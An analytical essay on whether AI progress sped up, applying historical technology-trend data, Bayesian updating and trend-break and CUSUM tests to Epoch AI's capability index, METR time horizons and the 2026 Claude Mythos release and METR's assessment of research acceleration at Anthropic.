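The rate of progress can also change without a jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 a year after that, but no record was as much as ten years ahead of AI Impacts' overall trend. Bridge spans grew more than a hundred times as fast after 1826 as before, yet the data contain no clear turning point. A policy that responds only to jumps would miss changes like these.

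### Accelerations that lasted

Whole economies have sped up too. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted growth rates to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three long periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. These fully count as faster growth regimes because each lasted as long as its cause did. Hanson saw the pattern as weak evidence that another such period could begin within a century.

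Two transitions are weak evidence for a forecast, and the early figures are rough reconstructions. Hanson also found that the change from farming to industry was the smoother of the two, so people living through it would have had no single jump to react to.

A much smaller acceleration shows how long recognition can take even with good data. American labour productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour, grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3 percent a year for about a decade before it slowed again. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), compared the change with economists' forecasts from the time and found that forecasters had been slow to recognise it, as they had been with the slowdown of the 1970s. The forecasters revised their long-run estimates a little at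 a time as new figures came in, which is a sensible way to treat noisy data but delays the response to a real change.

James Kahn and Robert Rich looked for a faster method in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007). They reasoned that if workers and companies expect lasting growth, consumption and pay should rise along with productivity. Their method would have detected the change within about two years using all three kinds of data. Productivity figures alone did not provide enough evidence. Two years is still a fifth of the time the faster growth lasted, and Kahn and Rich designed their method after the event. But their result is a good reason to collect evidence on the causes of AI progress, such as how researchers spend their time, instead of waiting for more benchmark scores.

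### Which cases resemble AI?

The estimated chance that a jump leads to faster progress depends heavily on which cases count as similar. AI Impacts' data support all of the following figures.

| Group of cases | Number with faster progress or a rate change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| All jumps of ten years or more | at least 14 of 88 | at least 16% |
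| Large, robust jumps with enough later data | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Of those seven, a new kind of technology | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Of those seven, a bigger version of an old one | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The last two rows separate the first giant stone building, the first telegraph cable, the transatlantic aircraft and the ceramic superconductor from the ship, the gun and the bridge. The split makes sense because a new kind of technology often has a lot of room for improvement, while an outsized version of an old one may already be near its limit. It also fits the causes of AI jumps discussed above. An unusually large training run is more like the Great Eastern, and a new training method is more like the aircraft or the superconductor. However, such a pattern is easy to find among seven cases when the outcomes are already known, and one of the four new technologies failed within weeks.

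Little in the table comes from the history of AI. AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, and found no jump of ten years in either. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest and is famous for starting the modern AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. An advance can be very important without producing a large jump on the measure people are watching.

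AI Impacts also found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 in measures of how well a product does its main job. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon are closer to the second kind, so large jumps in them should be rarer. But only six of the 38 trends measured how well a product does its main job, and none of the six had a large jump whose aftermath could serve as a guide.

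The biggest obstacle to applying any of these figures to Mythos is that its jump was much smaller. Each of the ten large jumps covered more years of expected progress than the trend before it had lasted. The 1987 superconductor, for example, was 140 years ahead of a trend that was 76 years old. Mythos was about four months ahead, or a sixth of the two years since AI's own trend break in 2024. AI Impacts would not have recorded a jump that small. Measurement error, an early release or a large training run could each explain a lead of four months, but none of them could explain a lead of a century.

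For an AI jump of that size and unknown cause, 70 percent is therefore much too high as a starting estimate. That figure comes from trends that people picked because they were abrupt, and a trend counted as a success if any one of its jumps came with a change of rate. The 43 percent figure comes from far larger jumps, and in two of them the fast progress came from entirely new materials or machines. An estimate closer to 16 percent is easier to defend, although that figure also comes from jumps of at least ten years and could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Good evidence of a new training method that can be improved further would justify a much higher estimate.

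## How long does it take to tell a jump from a change of trend?

The history of technology gives a starting estimate of how often a jump leads to faster progress, and each new release should raise or lower that estimate. The size of the change depends on how often jumps happen when the rate of progress hasn't changed. One release is rarely enough to tell a jump from a change of trend. When AI progress sped up in 2024, researchers needed almost two years to confirm it.

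### How far should one release move the estimate?

Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing a jump, an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a faster growth regime has begun. If it has, a jump of the observed size happens 60 percent of the time. If it hasn't, ordinary causes such as large training runs and measurement error still produce such a jump 15 percent of the time.

In 1,000 such situations, a faster regime would have begun in 100, and 60 of those would produce a jump. Of the other 900, 135 would produce a jump anyway. So 60 of the 195 jumps, or 31 percent, would come from a faster regime. A jump therefore roughly triples the probability of a faster regime, from 10 to 31 percent, but the rate of progress still probably hasn't changed.

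Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress is faster ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

A 10 percent probability of a faster regime is odds of 1 to 9. The jump is four times as likely under a faster regime, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31 percent. A second release with the same 4-to-1 evidence raises them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If the second release instead falls back to the old trend line, and that is four times as likely when nothing has changed, the probability returns to 10 percent. A second release that doesn't jump again is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. In this example, that happens 40 percent of the time under a faster regime and 85 percent of the time otherwise, so the probability would fall to 17 percent.

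The answer is sensitive to both assumptions. Each cell below gives the probability of a faster regime after one jump and then after two.

| Probability before any jump | Ordinary jumps rare (5%) | Ordinary jumps at 15% | Ordinary jumps common (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39%, then 88% | 17%, then 46% | 10%, then 17% |
| 10% | 57%, then 94% | 31%, then 64% | 18%, then 31% |
| 20% | 75%, then 97% | 50%, then 80% | 33%, then 50% |

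Two analysts who both start at 10 percent can therefore end up at 94 and 31 percent after seeing the same two jumps, because they disagree about how common jumps are in ordinary times. They can settle part of that disagreement by counting the jumps in earlier releases.

The rough figure of 16 percent from the history of technology is a probability after a jump, so it corresponds to the 31 percent in this example. Using it as the starting probability would count the jump twice. If each jump is 4-to-1 evidence, 16 percent after the first jump implies about 4.5 percent before it, and a second jump would raise the 16 percent to 43 percent.

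The calculation also assumes that the second jump is new evidence. After a one-time jump that lasts, every later model stays above the old trend line, so a string of such models can all reflect the same event. The analyst therefore has to check whether the next gain is also unusually large, rather than whether the next model is above the old trend line.

Selection causes a similar problem. Suppose ten models come out in a year and people discuss only the most impressive one. If each has a 15 percent chance of an ordinary jump, the chance that at least one jumps is 80 percent. News of a jump then raises the probability of an industry-wide speed-up from 10 percent to only 12. If just one of the ten jumped, the full record is evidence against a speed-up, which should have produced about six jumps.

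### Fitting one line or two

With several years of scores, an analyst can check whether two straight lines describe them better than one. Two lines always fit at least as closely, even if the true rate of progress never changed, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility.

Epoch AI ran this test on the 17 models that set a new record ECI score, out of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, its researchers fitted two lines that meet at that date and added up the squared distances between the lines and the scores. The total was smallest for a break on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

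They then compared the two models on AIC and BIC, two standard measures where lower is better. Both start with how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each number estimated from the data. A single line needs two numbers, a starting level and a slope. The two-line model needs four because it adds a second slope and a break date. AIC adds 2 per number, and BIC adds about 2.8 when there are 17 data points.

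| | Misfit before penalties | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 44.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines | 35.6 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Two lines do better on both measures. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the scores are 5.7 times as likely if there was a break as if there wasn't. That would raise a 50 percent probability of a break to 85 percent, but a 10 percent probability to only 39 percent. Four years of data on one index gave only slightly stronger evidence than the single jump in the example.

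Even that may be too generous, because the researchers searched for the break date. Random noise makes almost any straight trend look bent somewhere, and a search will find the sharpest apparent bend. The usual correction is to simulate thousands of histories with the same noise but no break, run the same search on each, and count how often the best date improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. If that happens in more than about 5 percent of simulations, the apparent break could easily be chance.

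Epoch AI's penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching for the best date can improve the fit by more than one ordinary parameter would. Counting the date as two parameters would raise the two-line model's BIC to 49.8, still slightly better than the single line's. Counting it as three would raise the BIC to 52.7, worse than the single line's, though the two-line model would still have the better AIC.

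Epoch AI also redrew the data at random 2,000 times, and two lines scored best in about 90 percent of the redrawn sets on AIC and 80 percent on BIC. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. Redrawing can't correct for the search, though, because a chance bend in the original scores would reappear in most of the redrawn sets. The estimates are also imprecise. The 90 percent interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

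### Watching each release as it arrives

A trend-break test uses years of past data, but a government or company has to decide what to do after each release. Factories face a similar problem when a machine may have started to drift. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this problem, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. An inspector keeps a running total of how far the results exceed what a properly working machine would produce, and stops the line when the total crosses a threshold.

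Take a company that normally gains 4 ECI points a quarter and would gain 8 if its rate of progress doubled. Halfway between them is 6. After each quarter, the analyst calculates

new total = old total + gain − 6,

and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. A one-quarter jump of 8 points takes the total to 2, and an ordinary gain of 4 the next quarter takes it back to zero. A doubled rate adds 2 every quarter, so the total goes 2, 4, 6, 8. With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes after a year.

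Real gains are noisier than this. Suppose they typically vary by 4 points from quarter to quarter because of measurement error and differences between models. A standard approximation then gives these averages.

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10 years | 13 months |
| 12 points | 30 years | 19 months |
| 16 points | 84 years | 25 months |
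| 20 points | over 230 years | 31 months |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but always lengthens the detection delay, because a higher threshold takes longer to reach whether or not the change is real. Each extra 4 points adds about six months of delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to roughly a third, since a long run of good luck is much less likely than a short one. An analyst who watches five companies separately would get false alarms about five times as often, or one every two years at the lowest threshold.

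Better measurement speeds up detection and reduces false alarms. If the noise were 2 points instead of 4, a threshold of 4 points would detect a doubled rate in about eight months and give a false alarm less than once in 60 years. The analyst also needs to know how large the noise is to set the threshold. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to Epoch AI's index that gives better-justified estimates of that uncertainty.

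### A test on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues used synthetic data, where they knew the right answer, to test how quickly they could detect a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In a typical set-up, they simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks between 2020 and 2030. The benchmarks got harder at a steady rate, while the models began to improve twice as fast at the start of 2027. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too high or too low to carry much information.

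They then used only the remaining scores, as a real observer would have to. They estimated every model's capability, fitted two lines to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was steeper than the earlier by more than a set factor. In their main example, they detected the doubling about three months after it began.

Of the conditions the researchers varied, noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered little, and they detected a fourfold or eightfold speed-up at nearly the same time as a doubling.

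Three months is much shorter than the 13 months in the CUSUM example, partly because the simulated world was much easier to observe. It had about 60 models a year, and in the typical set-up the noise in a model's capability was only about one month's worth of progress. Detecting a change this quickly also meant more false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and how long they watched.

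With so many false alarms, an alarm by itself is weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm at the average false-positive rate would raise a 10 percent probability to only 23 percent, less than the single jump did in the first example. At the lowest rate, it would reach 44 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for sequential data would be more reliable.

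### How long the 2024 speed-up took to confirm

The speed-up of 2024 provides a real detection delay to compare with the simulated one. METR gave the first public hint of the speed-up in March 2025, when it announced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR said the shorter doubling time of 2024 and 2025 might be a better guide to the future than the seven-month average, but only about six models supported the faster estimate.

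Stronger evidence came at the end of 2025, when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on real scores. They found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new time horizons from a larger set of tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The time horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period. This was the first time METR's data clearly supported the faster trend. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves followed in April.

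| Date | Evidence | Time since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR's first hint, from a few models | 11 months |
| End of 2025 | Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 1.95-fold speed-up | about 20 months |
| January 2026 | METR's new time horizons | almost 22 months |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI's test of forecasts on later data | 24 months |

It therefore took 11 months to see a hint of the change and almost two years to confirm it. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's own series to October 2024, which would shorten those delays to 5 and 15 months. On the ECI, the best model in January 2026 was about 13 points above the old trend, a gain that would have taken another 19 months at the old rate.

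Some of this delay was avoidable. Nobody could have run these tests in April 2024, because METR had not published the time horizon and Ho and colleagues had not built their scale. Researchers now update both measures regularly, but new records are still scarce. The 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data came out over four years, while the simulation had 17 models every three or four months, though not all of those set records.

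### A jump and a faster trend together

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later scores, which is a stricter test than how closely it fit past ones. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. A curve that only fits noise usually predicts badly, so this test gives flexible curves less of an advantage.

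On three of the four measures, this test favoured a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, plus a trend two to three times as steep. The researchers got similar results when they drew straight lines between record scores to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Several curves with steadily increasing growth also predicted well, so the data can't establish the exact rate or whether progress changed suddenly or gradually.

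A jump combined with a steeper trend may explain why the estimated break falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. That release, in September, is slightly outside the estimate's 90 percent interval. Epoch AI's earlier test required the old and new trend lines to meet at the break, which ruled out a jump. If progress jumped by about 3 points in September and then continued at the faster rate, the steeper line, extended backwards, would cross the old one in April. An analyst who rules out jumps can therefore get the date of a trend break wrong by months.

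This explanation benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups after reasoning models had proved important. In late 2024, an analyst would have had only one or two models on the new trend line and many other ways to divide the data.

### Was the speed-up temporary?

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online analysis from early 2026, accepts that progress sped up but predicts it will slow again. Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, and the analysis puts the newer rate at about tenfold. It attributes the speedup to companies' recent, large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total supply of chips. The writer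 expected that to happen in 2026 or 2027.

If the faster rate lasted two years and then ended, models would keep time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend predicted, which is a lead of about two years. That would be a real but temporary change of trend. One reader of the analysis thought the slowdown might already have begun, because the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time seemed to be growing at its earlier rate again after OpenAI's o3 (April 2025).

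Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, go further and argue that progress may soon level off. They describe the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning:

time horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning),

where *a* and *b* are constants. An S-curve rises ever faster until its midpoint, then slows. When one technology slows down just as another takes off, their product can look like a single exponential trend. Ge and colleagues estimate that basic abilities passed their midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens.

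Their curves fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours those curves. They measured errors in minutes, so missing a 160-minute time horizon by 20 percent counts about a thousand times as much as missing a 5-minute one by 20 percent, and the result depends mostly on the latest few models. They also had only 15 models, and their curves have more adjustable numbers than the exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous and present levelling off as a plausible alternative.

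They also fitted a single S-curve, which had the smallest error. Its midpoint is in June 2025, when the best time horizons were around 100 minutes. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so this one's ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and wasn't in their data, has an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January figures. The interval around that estimate runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so this estimate alone couldn't rule out the ceiling.

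Later results count against both predictions so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported an ECI score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If reasoning did pass its midpoint in June, something else has kept progress going.

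The underlying argument is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues argue that fast growth continues only while new breakthroughs replace old ones, and that past data can't guarantee the next breakthrough. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible.

### Could the scale have created the speed-up?

A more basic objection is that the units of capability may not be equal in size. Suppose the best models in four successive years score 120, 130, 140 and 150, so progress looks steady. Another scale could rank the same models in the same order but score them 120, 128, 140 and 156, and progress would seem to accelerate. An analyst who says the rate changed has to assume that a 10-point gain is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

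The ECI gets its spacing from the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced that curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and the line fitted equally well. Benchmark scores alone therefore don't determine the right spacing. A modest change of curve would probably leave the overall picture intact, but it might erase a difference of a few points between two models.

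The choice of benchmarks could matter more. People design new tests around what the best models are starting to do, which after 2024 increasingly meant mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. An index that adds many such tests will give more weight to the skills that reasoning models improved most. Epoch AI acknowledges that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Its fourth measure didn't speed up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

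Deliberate tuning to famous tests seems to explain little. Ho and colleagues compared models' capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies report with those on benchmarks that the companies ignore. The difference was two or three months of progress and could easily have been chance.

Time horizons have a similar weakness. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. So about a fifth of the growth rate depended on which tasks METR had chosen. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that the doubling time could be wrong if the people METR timed on the hardest tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easy ones. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

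The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where time horizons grow easily, seems to explain at most part of the speed-up. The best models did cross 30 minutes in late 2024, but the other dates don't fit well. GPT-4 was already in the easy range in March 2023, yet METR's new estimates for two versions of it, eight months apart, are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Time horizons also kept growing quickly after models had left the range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months. That calculation relies on only two models, both with wide error margins.

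The ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on coding and reasoning tasks and could share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Forecasts about particular abilities provide a check that doesn't depend on the spacing of a scale. Forecasters can predict when a model will first pass a fixed test. If models keep passing such tests years early, as happened with the coding benchmark that experts expected to last until 2030, then progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

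## Was the Claude Mythos jump of April 2026 the start of faster progress?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend, and observers soon disagreed about whether AI progress had sped up. Seven months later, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic that it had sped up, but estimated that the faster progress began about six months before Mythos.

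### How one jump gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

In the system card for Mythos, the document that reports the model's test results, Anthropic introduced AECI, a measure that combined the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of earlier record-setting Claude models and another to the scores of later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break between the lines at each of the three models before Mythos.

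The ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the rates behind both figures. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

A single jump would produce this pattern even if the rate of progress had never changed. Suppose Mythos was four months ahead of trend and its predecessors were exactly on it. A line that starts two months before Mythos covers six months' worth of progress in two, so it is three times as steep as the old trend. A line that starts four and a half months before Mythos covers eight and a half months' worth, so it is 1.9 times as steep. In general,

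slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend ÷ months since the break).

| Break placed at | Months before Mythos | Ratio from a four-month jump alone | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | about 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.28 |

The latest break date gives the largest ratio because it divides the same lead by the shortest time, but the short period also magnifies errors. Over two months, a 3-point change in one model's score moves the slope by 18 points a year, nearly enough to explain the difference between 3.0 and 4.28. The lower ratio is more reliable because it covers a longer period, but a four-month jump accounts for all of it. Neither ratio is evidence of faster progress beyond the jump itself.

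Anthropic acknowledged that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. It also wrote of the steeper slope that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not doubled its rate of progress. It relied most on interviews with the people behind the gains, who said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic kept the details secret, so the public couldn't check them. It had also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution. The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind.

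Anthropic also argued that only earlier models could have helped build Mythos, so any speed-up before its release would have come from those models, not Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was backward. He argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

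Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's figures for productivity. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt's own rule of thumb was

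speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × (researcher speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓.

The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, and he assumed that part would continue at the old pace. The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. A fourfold researcher speed-up gives 1.75 times the progress, and a little over fivefold doubles it. A 40-fold speed-up would give 5.4 times the progress, or 2.3 times with an exponent of 0.3, the lowest he considered somewhat plausible.

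But Greenblatt didn't believe the poll. He guessed that AI let Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula means 1.2 times the progress. Todd reached the same figure. Both disputed Anthropic's arithmetic but shared its view that AI assistance was probably too weak to explain Mythos.

### What outsiders could tell in April and May

Todd, who favoured a fluke or an unusually large training run as the explanation, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times the size. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* roughly estimated that its training compute was about what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicted. Compute could therefore explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less than the trend. The writer also suspected that Anthropic might have tuned its models to its internal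 benchmarks, and judged that Mythos was probably an outlier.

Another possibility was that Anthropic had caught up with its rivals. A company that has been behind can rise far above its own trend and still only reach the industry's. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, Mythos appeared to be on trend for the industry. This compared Mythos with the best models from any company instead of with earlier Claude models. As one of Todd's readers pointed out, the conversion used Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't a second measurement of the model.

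The time horizon could have provided an independent check, but Mythos was too capable for METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, that would grow to about 19 hours by April, while Todd estimated around 40 hours for Mythos from its AECI score. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart on 8 May, but noted that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its result of "at least 16 hours" was compatible with both figures, so it couldn't show whether Mythos was ahead of trend.

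Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos, and in its system card Anthropic placed it only 1.0 point above the old trend line. Mythos was 5.8 points above that line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. In late May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had not advanced beyond Mythos either.

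An analyst using the illustrative numbers from the previous section would have started with a 10 percent probability of a faster growth regime and raised it to 31 percent after Mythos. Two releases without a jump would have lowered it to 17 percent and then 9 percent.

That calculation would have wrongly treated the Opus models as Mythos's successors. They belonged to a smaller, cheaper line, and nine days was too short for Mythos to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. A fair test needed another model of Mythos's size, and outsiders had none to examine. Even in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

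### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own assessments changed over the following months. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the pace had already doubled. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, from about late September, and about 1.7 times in the card for a new Haiku model.

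On 5 November, METR published a more thorough investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which outsiders did not have in the spring. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

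| Estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, on AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

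The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies speed up their development. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR's access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

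METR has some claim to independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

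### Could the jump alone explain METR's estimate?

The 1.9-fold estimate covers a period with Mythos near the middle, so the jump must account for some of the increase. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made almost 23 months of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, putting it about 11 months ahead of its old trend. Mythos was four or five months ahead of that trend in April. If it was a one-time step, later models would have had to add the other six months or so.

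At the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5 times the old rate, the company would be only six months ahead by October, and the Mythos jump would account for most of that. So METR's statistical estimate doesn't rule out a large one-time step followed by only slightly faster progress.

The internal models are the best evidence against a single jump with no faster progress afterward. Mowshowitz had accepted the case for a single jump as valid, but argues that it fails once the chart includes these models. While dprkay agreed that METR had rebutted that explanation, he still found it hard to rule out a jump altogether, because Mythos was so much better than Opus 4.7. In dprkay's preferred account, capability jumped with Mythos, then improved at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026, and only recently began improving at twice the old rate.

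Mythos also looks less unusual against the new line. If progress had run at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, a model released in April should have been about five months ahead of the old trend, and Mythos was almost exactly that far ahead. On this reading, Mythos was an ordinary point on a steeper line, and the exception was Opus 4.6, which was still on the old trend in February. Straight lines are probably too simple for data this sparse, but the comparison shows that whether a model counts as a jump depends on the trend used to judge it.

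Mythos probably didn't start the acceleration, because researchers need time to learn how to use a new model, and the models they build with it take months to train. Dprkay therefore found it more plausible that an acceleration with no such delay began with Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A version that started the acceleration ten weeks after an early form of Mythos gave a similar slope, 1.69 times the old one, so we can't tell from the scores when the acceleration began.

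### Did the whole industry speed up?

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress. The second explanation is the opposite of the suspicion in April that Anthropic had tuned its models to its own tests.

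Epoch AI's public scores give a rough check on whether progress sped up. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is 1.3 times the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI measured after the 2024 trend break. But Epoch AI changed its method in between, and the uncertainty in the Gemini score alone would allow anything from no speed-up to a rate 1.45 times as fast.

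nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started that year, offered a different explanation in November 2026. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models and took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company had therefore sped up once, and the industry was not moving at four times its original pace. Nostalgebraist asked why the second break could not be the same improvement in reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic.

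This explanation could still hold if METR is right about training compute, because a company can shift more of its compute from initial training to reinforcement learning, the main method for improving reasoning, without increasing the total any faster. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic used the method lightly at first. METR instead judges that AI assistance now causes most of the acceleration, a judgement that depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

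Forecasts depend on why Anthropic sped up. If it adopted a method that OpenAI already had, its faster progress could last only as long as that method keeps improving, and would imply little about the rest of the industry. If AI is now doing much of Anthropic's research, other companies should speed up too as they automate theirs.

### How plausible is AI as the main cause?

If METR's guess of 80 percent is AI's share of the extra progress, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help and 1.9 times with it. In April, Greenblatt and Todd estimated that AI increased the rate by only a fifth. Either AI became far more helpful in six months, or some of these estimates are badly wrong.

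| When | Source | Estimated researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Poll of Anthropic's staff | 4 times |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | 1.55 times |
| July 2026 | Thomas Kwa of METR | more than 2 times |
| November 2026 | Ajeya Cotra of METR | about 10 times |
| November 2026 | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff | about 12 times |

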